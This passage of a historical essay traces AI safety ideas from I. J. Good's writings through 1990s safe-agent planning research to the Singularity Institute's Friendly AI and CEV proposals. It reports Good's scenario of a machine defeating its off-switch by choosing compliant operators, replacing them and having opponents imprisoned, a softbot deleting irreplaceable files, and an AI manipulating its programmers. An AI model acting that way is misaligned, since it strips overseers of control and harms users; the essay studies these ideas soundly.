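The section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four of the paper's fifty or so pages. Most of the rest is a theory of memory and meaning. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a thought corresponds to activity in a *cell assembly*, a large group of neurons that excite one another. Good added *subassemblies*, smaller groups that several assemblies can share and that stay active for a while after an assembly stops firing. He suggested that the meaning of a statement lies in the subassemblies it leaves active, because these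 affect what the hearer thinks next.

He even gave a formula for this. In simplified form, the meaning of a statement *S* consists of the following quantity for every possible next thought *A*:

log [P(*A* | told that *S* is true) / P(*A* | told that *S* is false)]

Suppose a man has a 40% chance of thinking next of his umbrella if he hears that it is raining, and a 5% chance if he hears that it is not. The ratio is 8, so umbrellas are part of what the statement means to him. If he is equally likely to think of breakfast in both cases, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and breakfast is not part of the meaning.

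Good thought meaning was relevant to machine design because storing meanings takes fewer links than storing wordings. If people can express each of two facts in 100 ways, linking every wording of one to every wording of the other takes 10,000 links, while linking their meanings takes one. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to depend on a very large artificial neural network that learned from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. Later AI did develop in this direction, although without the tiny radio transmitters he imagined connecting the neurons.

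The space the paper gives to each subject helps to explain how colleagues read it. According to an abstract of the *Advances in Computers* volume, which one catalogue dates to 1966, the editors were convinced that applying computers to areas akin to human thinking was one of the most active frontiers of the field. Good's theory of meaning suited that interest and, unlike his remark about docility, gave other researchers formulas to criticise and experiments to try.

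### Proposals of 1959 and 1962

Good had already made the core of the argument in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, which IBM printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Most of the lecture concerns neurons, the structure of the cortex and how machines might learn, and about a third of it assesses Rosenblatt's Perceptron, rather critically. Near the end, Good wrote that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and all the problems of science and technology would be handed over to machines. He thought the result might be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

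This is a more demanding condition than docility, because it concerns what the machine is trying to do. In the lecture, but not in the later paper, Good also argued that work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers was especially important because it would lengthen the transition from no very good machines to many exceedingly good ones, giving people time to adapt. He expected the transition to be very short otherwise, because he thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the critical size.

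In his 1962 essay, Good thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then probably cost many times as much, and one with that of a baby Newton only a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Medicine would make great advances every month. The machines would also have to give useful political and economic advice, at least to deal with the overpopulation and unemployment they had caused.

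Good feared that several ultraintelligent machines would come into conflict, so he wanted there eventually to be only one, under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together. "Oracles of the world unite!" he joked. This raises a difficulty, because two machines that can decide to merge are not obviously under anyone's control.

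Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In the IBM lecture he had estimated 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives 1978 as the central date and a range of about 1972 to 1988. By 1965 he said only that such a machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century.

Good's cost estimates were just as loose. In 1962 he based his estimate on the number of neurons in the human cortex, about 10 billion, each with perhaps a hundred branches. He then conceded that the figure might be too high because electronic parts would be so much faster. The 1965 paper gives $100 billion for simulating every neuron in a brain at $10 each, a thousand times the figure in the IBM lecture.

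### The proposed association

Good made his most practical proposal in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), a survey that divides computers into thirteen generations, the last five still to come. He argued that even if an ultraintelligent machine was unlikely to arrive soon, its effects, good or bad, would be so enormous that it was not too early to consider the possibility. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed "the implications and the safeguards" by 1980, and proposed that somebody start an association for this purpose.

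The article also contains a careful answer to Turing's idea of turning off the power, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces. Good thought the machine could defeat this plan one reasonable step at a time:

- It could recommend its own operators, and suggest good pay for them.
- It could choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs.
- It could replace the operators with robots.
- It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and later imprisoned or executed.

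The switch keeps working, but nobody who wants to use it can reach it. Unlike Wiener's operator, who lacked timely information, Good's operators may have plenty of information but not want to act on it. Good concluded that people must watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

Good was less alarmed than most later writers by the possibility that machines would replace humanity. He reasoned that if the machines were not conscious, the result would be a "zombie world" with a utility of zero. He considered this preferable to many human societies, which he thought had negative utility because they kept most people in misery.

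### A statistician's sideline

Good was never employed to study the control of machines. He was born in December 1916 and attended Jesus College, Cambridge, according to organism.earth's *Irving John Good*. During the war he worked at Bletchley Park, where he was Turing's chief statistician for much of the time, according to *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from a book by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat. Good and Turing discussed intelligent machines and automatic chess players there. Both later joined the University of Manchester, where their former section head, Max Newman, was planning a computer.

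By the time of the IBM lecture, Good was working for the Royal Naval Scientific Service. When the 1965 paper appeared, he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. In 1967 he moved to Virginia Tech as a distinguished professor of statistics, on a higher salary than the university's president. He had money and standing, but his chair was in statistics, and much of the 1965 paper concerns the statistical problem of estimating the probability of events that have never happened.

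Good published his writings on the subject in four unrelated places, so a reader of one had no particular reason to look at the others. The four were an IBM research report, an anthology of speculations that he edited, a series on computing, and the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*.

### Did anyone respond?

Muehlhauser, who headed the Singularity Institute in 2012, concluded that the 1970 article's discussion of machine superintelligence had gone unnoticed for four decades. He believed that his own 2012 paper would be the first to cite the article for that discussion. The article did have readers, however, and reportedly became briefly famous for revealing details of Good's secret wartime work.

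Muehlhauser's own timeline contains one possible exception to his claim. Julius Lukasiewicz wrote in 1974 that human survival might depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine might take over and make the human race redundant. The passage plainly echoes Good, but both ideas are already in the 1965 paper, so it does not show that Lukasiewicz had read the later one. A single overlooked footnote would disprove Muehlhauser's claim, but nobody seems to have acted on the proposal for an association. The closest anyone came was probably the meeting at Villa Serbelloni two years later, where the participants postponed the matter.

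The 1965 argument did much better, reaching a large readership through Playboy's *The Mind of the Machine* (1968). The essay described Good as a scientist who had given the matter much thought. It quoted his remark that building an ultraintelligent machine would be "playing with fire", and that fire had once helped people keep the other animals at bay. It added that this time people might be the other animals. It also quoted his sentence about the last invention, but left out the condition that the machine be docile. Most of the essay concerns jobs, population and leisure.

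The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good's definition in *The coming technological singularity* (1993), and the argument has been standard in the subject since. Barrat finds that writers who quote the famous paragraph still nearly always omit the condition and the paper's opening sentence.

### Good's change of mind

Good came to doubt that opening sentence. In 1998 he received the Computer Pioneer Award of the IEEE Computer Society and wrote a short third-person biography for it, which nobody read out at the ceremony. His longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy after Good's death. In it Good recalled writing that survival depended on an ultraintelligent machine, and said he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and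 called people lemmings.

This is better evidence than a friend's recollection, because the words are Good's own. Barrat, who had expected to find an optimist and shares the gloomier opinion, calls the change a U-turn, which is a little strong given that Good had mentioned extermination in 1959 and an uncertain sign in 1965. Good's view changed most clearly on rivalry between nations. In 1962 he expected the American and Russian machines to settle the problem by joining together, but by 1998 he thought the rivalry would prevent people from keeping control.

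### Why AI's founders did not take it up

The usual explanation is that capable machines were too far away, and John McCarthy said something like this at the Serbelloni meeting. But in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum filed in May 1973, he wrote that machines would ultimately be able to do any intellectual task people can do, only faster and more reliably. In a letter before the meeting, he had said that nobody knew how long this would take because some fundamental discoveries had not yet been made.

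Opinions varied widely in a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Donald Michie reported the poll in "Machines and the Theory of Intelligence" (*Nature*, 1973). According to *Michie Survey* (2015) by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, about a third of the participants expected machines to match human intelligence in 20 years, another third in 50, and the rest later. The same source reports that, of those who answered a question about an ultimate "takeover" by machines, about half thought the risk negligible, nearly all the others thought it substantial, and few thought it overwhelming.

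The most sceptical third may have done nothing because they thought human-level machines were far off. That does not explain why anyone who expected such machines by 1992 and also saw a substantial risk did nothing, though the two answers may have come largely from different people. Any account has to rely heavily on the poll because little other evidence survives. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*, which counts 63 respondents, compares them with a collection that contains only eleven other predictions from before 1980.

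Money is a plausible second reason, and Powell counts it among the motives at Serbelloni. Researchers who depend on a few sponsors have good reason not to tell them that success might be a disaster. But this explains public silence better than a lack of private work, which would have needed very little money.

Temperament probably mattered too, although it is hard to measure. Most of those polled thought that success in machine intelligence would enrich human intellectual and cultural life, and people generally expect good to come of what they choose to build. Good's manner may not have helped, since he mixed his warnings with puns, megakeyneses and remarks about ultraintelligent whales. He seems to have known this, because he wrote that his claims might appear fanciful but were to him "very real and urgent".

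Some AI researchers did discuss machines more intelligent than people. Marvin Minsky of MIT, another founder of AI, wrote in 1966 that programs able to improve themselves would start a rapid evolutionary process. He thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. Edward Fredkin, also of MIT, told Pamela McCorduck for *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of AI, that a machine a million times smarter than its owner would be very hard to keep as a slave.

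These remarks suggest that the founders had probably thought of the problem, but they had no method for working on it, and Good had not given them one. Minsky addressed control in half a sentence, which Playboy quoted in 1968. He wondered whether people could keep some sort of control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to".

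## Safe software agents as ordinary computer science, 1994 to 2001

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), subtitled "a call to arms", the University of Washington computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni proposed a method for controlling much simpler machines than Good's. Etzioni worked on *softbots*, programs that carry out errands on a computer by issuing commands as a human user would. The paper appeared at AAAI's conference, where AI researchers ordinarily reported their results.

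The title refers to Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), in which the First Law forbids a robot to injure a person or, through inaction, let a person come to harm. The Second Law requires a robot to obey people, except where an order conflicts with the First. Weld and Etzioni adopted this order of priority, putting the avoidance of harm before obedience.

"The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)" gives two examples of agents that follow instructions too literally. A construction robot told to fill a pothole does so, but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A softbot, or software robot, told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

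Wiener's bottle factory went wrong in the same way, and he advised getting the purpose right before starting the machine. Weld and Etzioni wanted to give the agent constraints that would apply to every order, so that a user in a hurry could just say "free some disk space."

### How the planner represents actions and harm

Their method extends a *planner*, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal. The planner stores the present state as a list of simple statements, such as "paper.tex is a file". It also stores what must be true before each action and what changes afterwards. For instance, one effect of deleting paper.tex is that paper.tex is no longer a file.

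A side effect is a change that the goal does not mention. An ordinary planner accounts for a side effect only if it interferes with the goal or a later step. If the goal is to free space, such a planner treats deleting a thesis and deleting a duplicate photograph as equally good options.

Weld and Etzioni considered using a utility function that gives a low number to any outcome in which the thesis is gone. They decided against it because the agent would then have to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case would have to examine every plan. They also rejected requiring the agent to prove in a general logic that each action was harmless, since the proofs would take too long. They chose two kinds of constraint that are less expressive than a utility function but fit easily into existing planners.

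The first kind, *dont-disturb*, takes a statement *C* and forbids the agent to make it false at any point in the plan. In symbols, for every way θ of filling in the variables of *C*, and for every step *j* of the plan:

if W₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then Wⱼ ⊨ *C*θ

Here W₀ describes the world at the start, Wⱼ describes it after the *j*th action, and ⊨ means that the statement on the right follows from the description on the left. The agent has to preserve only what was true when it received the order. If a user wants all of Al Gore's files kept private and one of them is already public, the agent does not have to hide it, but it must not expose any others.

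Using the starting state as the baseline means that an agent that does nothing violates no constraint, so any set of constraints is consistent. Without this baseline, constraints from different people might contradict each other, and no program can detect every contradiction in a logic of this kind.

The second kind of constraint, *restore*, is for tidiness. The statement may become false while the agent is working, but must be true again when it finishes. For example, an agent that unpacks a compressed file to read it should compress it again afterwards. If the user's goal requires the statement to stay false, the agent may violate a restore constraint but not a dont-disturb constraint.

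### The disk-space example

Suppose the user's constraint is

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file))

where ∨ means "or". Anything that starts out as a file must then either remain one or have a copy on tape. The agent, told to free disk space, looks for actions that would help and finds one that deletes paper.tex.

Before it adds any action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and works out the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. For this deletion the answer is "if paper.tex is not on tape". Since the answer is something other than "never", the planner has to apply one of four repairs:

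- It can disavow the effect, if the effect was already true at the start. An agent may delete a temporary file that it created itself, because no such file existed when the order came.
- It can confront an effect that happens only under some condition, by making sure the condition is false. If a clean-up command deletes only files marked as temporary, the planner can have the mark removed from paper.tex first.
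- It can evade the violation by making another part of the constraint true. Here that means copying paper.tex to tape before deleting it.
- It can refuse the action and look for another way to free the space.

The first repair fails for paper.tex because the file existed at the start, and the second fails because the delete command always deletes. The agent must therefore either copy the file to tape or leave it alone. If the tape drive is broken and there is nothing else to delete, it should refuse the order.

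The test takes little computation. Computation time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the number of statements in the constraint, so checking an action with three effects against a constraint with two statements takes about six comparisons. The effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer plans to examine, which can make the planner faster, but the planner may also have to search much longer for a safe plan, or may never stop.

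The guarantee covers only what the constraint mentions. A command that emptied paper.tex but left its name in the directory would free space without violating the constraint, because paper.tex would still be a file. Deleting paper.tex would also be allowed if there were a tape copy from last year, even if the user had since rewritten the last three chapters. Wiener's problem of badly stated purposes therefore applies to constraints too. Constraints are somewhat easier to fix, because people can correct a standing constraint once and use it for every later order, but they usually discover the mistake only after someone has lost a file.

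### Tidying up, and what the planner assumes

The planner handles restore constraints in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the user's goal without regard to mess, then adds clean-up goals and meets as many as it can. Cleaning can make new messes, as when wiping a counter knocks crumbs onto the floor, so the planner also checks the clean-up actions and may have to add steps to sweep the floor or catch the crumbs.

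If two actions would achieve the goal but only one leaves a mess that cannot be undone, the first phase may well choose the wrong one. Letting the planner reconsider that choice could mean searching through every safe plan. Weld and Etzioni reported that the problem did not arise in the cases they investigated, such as searching through compressed mail for a message. They attributed this to the ease of reversing most actions in kitchens and on computers. Actions on highways and in hospitals are presumably harder to reverse.

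Weld and Etzioni mostly set aside the second half of the First Law, which covers harm through inaction. An agent that protected people from their own mistakes would have to guess what they were trying to do and when they had finished. The two researchers expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying. It might also refuse useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

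The paper's strongest assumptions, which come from the planning methods of the time, are that the agent knows everything relevant about the starting state, that nobody else changes anything while it works, and that each action has exactly the effects in its description. None of these is true of an office computer, let alone a road. The paper calls weakening these assumptions its most important open question and does not claim to have found the right way to formalise harm.

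### Rechecking an agent that learns

Diana Gordon, of the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, worked on a problem that the planner does not address. If an agent learns from experience after a designer has verified that its plan is safe, the plan changes and the verification no longer applies. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), a 59-page paper in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, Gordon cited the call to arms and presented her work as a response to it.

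She thought the First Law was too general to program and wanted to replace it with specific rules that a computer could test, such as "Never delete a user's file". Her method represents an agent's plan as a *finite-state automaton*, a diagram of the states the agent can be in and the actions that move it between them. In her running example, a rover on another planet collects samples and hands them to a second rover, which delivers them to a lander. The lander can receive samples, transmit data to Earth or pause.

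Gordon considered two types of rule. An *invariance* rule forbids something at all times. For example, the second rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting. A *response* rule requires one event to follow another. For example, whenever the first rover hands over samples, the lander must eventually receive some.

A *model checker* tests such rules by going through every state that the agents can reach together. If a rule fails, the checker produces a sequence of actions that breaks it. The search time grows quickly as agents are added, because every state of one can occur with every state of the others. Three agents with 45 states each have 45³, or 91,125, combined states. A rover that has to adapt to a storm may not have time to repeat the whole search after every small change.

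Gordon's first result is that some changes need no check. If the lander's transmitter breaks, the agent can learn to stop using it by deleting that action from the plan. The new plan allows only sequences of actions that the old plan allowed, and all of those obeyed the rules, so the new plan does too. The same reasoning covers any change that only narrows the conditions for moving between states.

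Changes that add possibilities are more dangerous. If the lander learns to transmit in a state where it previously had to wait, it may be transmitting when the rover delivers. Gordon wrote quicker tests for these changes that examine only the part of the plan that learning has altered. For one common type of change, for example, the test for an invariance rule only has to check whether the rule forbids the newly permitted action.

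She timed these tests on randomly generated plans for three agents, averaging 30 runs for each figure. The table gives the results for changes that add an action to an existing connection between states.

| Type of rule | States per agent | Full check | Quick test | Speed-up | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | 25 | 0.024 seconds | 0.000001 seconds | about 24,000 times | none |
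| Invariance | 45 | 0.21 seconds | 0.000002 seconds | about 100,000 times | none |
| Response | 25 | 97 seconds | 0.000007 seconds | about 14 million times | 33% |
| Response | 45 | 48 minutes | 0.000006 seconds | about 480 million times | 50% |

The half-billion-fold speed-up in Gordon's summary comes from the last row, and it is a best case. The quick test for response rules never approves an unsafe change, but on the larger plans half of its verdicts were false alarms. The full check also did more work, because it found every error, about 12,500 per run on average, while the quick test gave only a yes or no. A more careful method, which rechecked everything the change could affect, was only 16% faster than the full check on the larger plans, and the difference was not statistically significant.

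Gordon answered that an agent could tolerate false alarms because it could try many changes in the time one full check would take. This is reasonable when the agent has many equally useful changes to choose from, but less convincing in an emergency, when the test may wrongly reject the only change that would save the rover.

Gordon worried that antivirus programs might evolve to behave like viruses. She also cited a 1991 failure at AT&T. During a power shortage in New York, the company switched to its own generators to help the local utilities, then lost power. The failure spread through its telephone network to air traffic control and stopped flights nationwide. People had made the decision to switch, but Gordon expected software to make more decisions of this kind. Like Weld and Etzioni, she thought a reasonable adjustment might have terrible results even if the machine making it was no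 smarter than its makers.

### Safety constraints in a working office

David Pynadath and Milind Tambe, of the University of Southern California, had an advantage over the earlier authors because colleagues were already using their agents. The system, Electric Elves, was a group of software assistants that helped researchers and a project assistant with their daily activities. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) report in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* that the agents ran around the clock for months and made many thousands of decisions about when to act on their own and when to hand a decision to a person.

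The agents made these decisions with a *Markov decision process*, a model of a series of choices with uncertain results, in which the agent chooses the course of action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a user is late for a meeting, and her agent estimates a 90% chance that she would be happy to cancel (a utility of 2) and a 10% chance that she badly needs the meeting (a utility of −10). Cancelling then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8. If interrupting her to ask has an expected utility of 0.5, the agent cancels.

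The calculation is correct, but the numbers may be wrong, and the user may know that this particular meeting is with the head of her department. Users of the Elves sometimes wanted to influence the agents' reasoning, for example to make sure that the agents left the decision to them in certain circumstances.

*Revisiting Asimov's First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) lets people forbid or require certain behaviour by an agent. It defines four types of safety constraint and changes the standard method of calculating the best policy so that the agent must respect them. A rule such as "never cancel this meeting without asking" would then hold even if the agent calculated that cancelling was better. Pynadath and Tambe proved that their algorithm was correct and reported results from the office.

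This approach drops one of the 1994 assumptions, that the effects of an action are certain. It also combines two approaches that Weld and Etzioni had treated as alternatives, because the agent maximises a number but constraints set by people take priority over it. The proof covers only the algorithm, so it does not guarantee that users will think of the right constraints.

The Elves caused some mild trouble. *Electric Elves* (2008), a retrospective on almost a dozen assistants that ran for seven months, draws lessons about privacy and social norms in offices. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm by AI systems, now lists the Elves under "Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms". Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues (2008) wrote that a related travel-monitoring system, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA eventually used, did not go exactly as planned either.

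### Who paid, and what colleagues thought

Ordinary research funders paid for this work. Weld and Etzioni thanked a University of Washington research fund, the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation for a total of six grants. The Office of Naval Research also supported Gordon, who worked in a Navy laboratory. These sponsors were funding research on planning, learning and software agents, and the researchers could study safety as part of it without needing a donor who was especially interested in the future of humanity.

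The researchers had no trouble finding venues either. The three main papers appeared at AAAI's conference, in a leading journal and in an established workshop series on agents. Asimov's laws were a respectable enough subject that *Computer*, a magazine of the engineers' professional society IEEE, had just published a two-part article on them, *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993).

Few researchers explicitly answered the 1994 call to arms, although they had every practical opportunity. Gordon's paper came six years later, and Pynadath and Tambe's came seven years later. Only three of the twelve items in the 2001 paper's bibliography are about Asimov's laws: his own story, the call to arms and Gordon's reply. *Asimovian Multiagents*, which Tambe wrote some years later with Schurr, Varakantham, Barbara Grosz of Harvard and other colleagues, still describes researchers as having only begun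 to examine the laws as a source of guarantees. Counting explicit replies misses people who worked on the same problem under another name, such as software safety, which already had its own literature.

There is little sign that anyone thought the authors eccentric. They seem to have been slightly wary of the science fiction themselves, since they wrote in a footnote to the 1994 paper that "The First Law of Agenthood" would be a more accurate title, but that they kept "Robotics" as a tribute to Asimov. The sharpest criticism came later, from Robin Murphy, who works on rescue robots. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, she wrote that she felt ill whenever a graduate student talked of designing robots to obey Asimov's laws. She recalled a researcher who told the press that his robot met the First Law, when it only steered away from sources of heat. Murphy objected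 to the laws as a distraction from how badly robots and humans worked together in practice, rather than as alarmism.

This work was probably received differently from Wiener's for several reasons. The researchers wrote about existing programs in their colleagues' notation, and their papers ended with algorithms and proofs that a student could extend. They also presented safety as a condition of success. Weld and Etzioni warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers found a credible way to make them safe.

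### Etzioni's poll of 2016

Etzioni later became chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and one of the best-known critics of the fear of superintelligence. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes his view that the popular dystopian vision of AI is wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". Samuel had made a similar argument in his reply to Wiener, that a machine has no will of its own.

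In early March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers whom the society honours for significant and sustained contributions to AI. As he explained in MIT Technology Review (2016), he wanted a more accurate picture of what leading researchers believed. The survey quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows replied, or 41%. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

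| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

According to the headline of Etzioni's article, experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. But respondents had answered only a question about when superintelligence would arrive, and someone who expects it in 40 years can still be worried about it. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had answered "more than 25 years", was worried, and he and Allan Dafoe wrote a rebuttal in MIT Technology Review, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

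Etzioni had complained that the main data in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys of researchers. Dafoe and Russell also argued that he had missed why the book was influential. In their view, its influence came from its explanations, which a different survey could not refute.

Both sides could cite the answers, Etzioni because 92.5% of the Fellows who responded expected no superintelligence before 2041, and his opponents because 75% expected it eventually. The third option covers everything from 26 years to a thousand, so it doesn't show whether the majority thought the problem was one for their students or for people in the distant future. More than half of the Fellows did not respond, and nobody can tell whether they would have answered differently.

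Etzioni's poll is good evidence that hardly any experts thought superintelligence was near, because it polled a better-defined group than most surveys of the subject did. This helps explain why so few established researchers were working on superintelligence, though it does not show that they were right to leave it alone.

This position is consistent with Etzioni's earlier work. The softbot of 1994 is dangerous because it follows a careless order, and its designers can make it safer with better constraints. Someone who thinks of all machine risk this way may reasonably expect engineers to deal with it as agents improve. But his later argument has the same weakness as Samuel's, because a machine can do harm without a will of its own, as the softbot does when it destroys the user's files.

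The 1994 method may also not work for machines more capable than people, because it requires designers to list every action an agent might take and describe all the effects in advance. They can do this for a program that copies and deletes files. It would be much harder for a machine that found new ways of reaching its goals, as Wiener and Good expected advanced machines to do.

Etzioni continued to favour some controls. In an opinion article for The New York Times, he proposed a replacement for Asimov's three laws, and Robohub reprinted his proposal. The first rule would subject an AI system to all the laws that apply to its human operator. That rule deals with responsibility after harm has occurred, whereas a dont-disturb constraint was meant to prevent the harm.

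## Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2014

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 and planned to build a machine far more intelligent than any person. He had left middle school because of poor health, never attended high school or university, and taught himself computing.

On New Year's Day 2000, Yudkowsky posted "The Plan to Singularity" to three mailing lists, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He and his readers used *singularity* to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. In July he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who also provided its first funding. By September he had declared large parts of the plan obsolete. The institute operated from the Atlanta area until it moved to California in 2005.

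Yudkowsky wanted to write a *seed AI*, a program that starts out less capable than a person but understands its own design and keeps improving it. I. J. Good had described such a process in 1965 but left it to others to start.

### When the plan began to look dangerous

In blog posts from 2008, Yudkowsky recalled that in the late 1990s he had expected any superintelligence to do what was right automatically, because it would understand morality better than people do. The mistake was to treat understanding as a motive. A chess program that improves finds better ways to win, but winning remains its only goal. A machine might likewise understand exactly what people consider right and have no reason to act on it.

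The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places this realisation, which Yudkowsky called his "naturalistic awakening", between 2000 and 2003. Documents from the time show a gradual change. The founders put the word "Friendly" into the institute's purpose in July 2000, so they already thought an AI's goals needed some care. When Yudkowsky invited donations in April 2001, he remarked that the world was moving just a little closer to the horizon (*SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, 2001). In his notice for the Foresight Institute, he wrote that the Singularity Institute was also beginning to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects". That July the Singularity Institute began work on Flare, a programming language for writing AI, which it cancelled in 2003.

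Yudkowsky had come to see superintelligence as dangerous by default by 2003 at the latest, and by May 2004 the institute had made proof of safety a condition of building it. Its new director, Emerson (2004), told supporters in *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* that the institute would not begin any project with a major potential for existential risk until it had proof that the result would be good for all of humanity.

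The institute did not give up the aim itself. In the same bulletin Emerson described the design for the AI as close to completion, announced that the development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky, and appealed for more programmers. In 2008 the institute supported the launch of OpenCog, an AGI project led by Ben Goertzel, its director of research. Its stated purpose changed slowly:

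| Years | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, stable AGI that can modify itself |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI and foster a community of researchers |
| From 2013 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and build it "as necessary" |

Yudkowsky changed his mind about the danger within a few years, but the institute kept the option of building a superintelligence in its purpose for at least another decade. This helps explain why Burden et al. could not find the date when the institute changed course.

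### The design in *Creating Friendly AI*

*Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute published on its website in June 2001, is a book-length plan for the goals of a seed AI. Yudkowsky opposed restraining a machine with rules like Asimov's, because a machine that can rewrite itself and wants something the rules forbid has every reason to look for a gap in them. He wanted a machine with no wish to do what the rules forbid. The institute later made this case to a wider public with "3 Laws Unsafe", a website it planned for the release of the film *I, Robot* in July 2004.

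The central part of the design has four steps:

1. The AI has one top-level goal, Friendliness, and every other goal gets its value from that one. It wants electricity, for example, only because electricity helps it to be Friendly. It also has a reason to protect the top-level goal when it rewrites itself, because a version without that goal would do less good.
2. The AI treats its description of Friendliness as a guess about something outside itself, which may be wrong. What its programmers tell it is evidence about the right answer and does not settle the matter.
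3. The AI examines how it came to have its goals. If it finds that a programmer made a typing error, it discounts the result, because the programmer did not mean to type it.
4. The AI learns the principles behind its programmers' moral judgements, such as fairness or dislike of suffering. It can then apply them to new cases, and notice when a programmer's prejudice conflicts with them.

The second step is the most important for control. Suppose the AI thinks it 80% likely that the people of a town would rather keep a park than have a car park. A programmer, who is right about such things nine times out of ten, tells it they would prefer the car park. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they want the park falls to

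0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

so the AI changes its plans. If it held its goal to be correct by definition, it would regard the programmer's remark as an obstacle. Weld and Etzioni's planner could not suspect that somebody had written its constraint badly. Yudkowsky's AI would go looking for such mistakes.

The plan depends on telling the AI, in code, what the programmers' statements are evidence about. If they are evidence about what the programmers will approve of, the AI might do best by manipulating the programmers. Yudkowsky raised a similar objection against Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who wanted machines to learn what makes people happy. If the statements are evidence about what is really good for people, somebody has to define that, and *Creating Friendly AI* did not define it in terms a computer could use. In 2004 Emerson described the work as an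 informal precursor to a formal theory that the institute was still trying to complete.

### *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*

In May 2004 Yudkowsky proposed an answer to this question in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, another self-published paper. He argued that the AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions. He did not want the programmers to write their own morality into a machine that might run the world forever. Ancient Athenians who did so would have made slavery permanent, and people today presumably have blind spots of their own.

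Yudkowsky began with the case of one person, Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred decided on box A, but in the sense that matters to him, he wants box B. Someone who knows where the diamond is and wants to help him will give him box B.

The AI would extend this reasoning much further. It would predict what each person would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further in one another's company. Yudkowsky expected the predictions to vary in quality, and named three ways in which they could go wrong:

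- *Spread* is uncertainty about the result. Fred might turn out a pacifist or a general, depending on which books he read first.
- *Muddle* is conflict within one person, who may want both to forgive an enemy and to ruin him.
- *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. The diamond is a short distance away, but a wish that would take him a thousand years of reflection to understand is a long one.

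The AI would then combine the predictions and act only where they agreed strongly. Yudkowsky called this process an *initial dynamic*, because it would run once and then hand over to whatever arrangement matched humanity's predicted wishes. He also considered letting one person see the outcome and veto it. That person could not change the outcome, because this would let them choose the future for everyone.

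He hoped the plan would give people less reason to fight over who built the first superintelligence. If two hostile groups programmed the same calculation correctly, both would get the same result, because it would depend on what all people wanted, not on the programmers' views.

### How much agreement is enough?

Yudkowsky gave guidelines, but no figures, for how much agreement an action should need. He thought blocking an action should be easier than bringing it about, and that the more narrowly an action would determine the future, the more agreement it should need.

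A simple rule shows how much depends on the missing figures. Suppose the AI scores each action as

score = (% in favour) − *k* × (% against)

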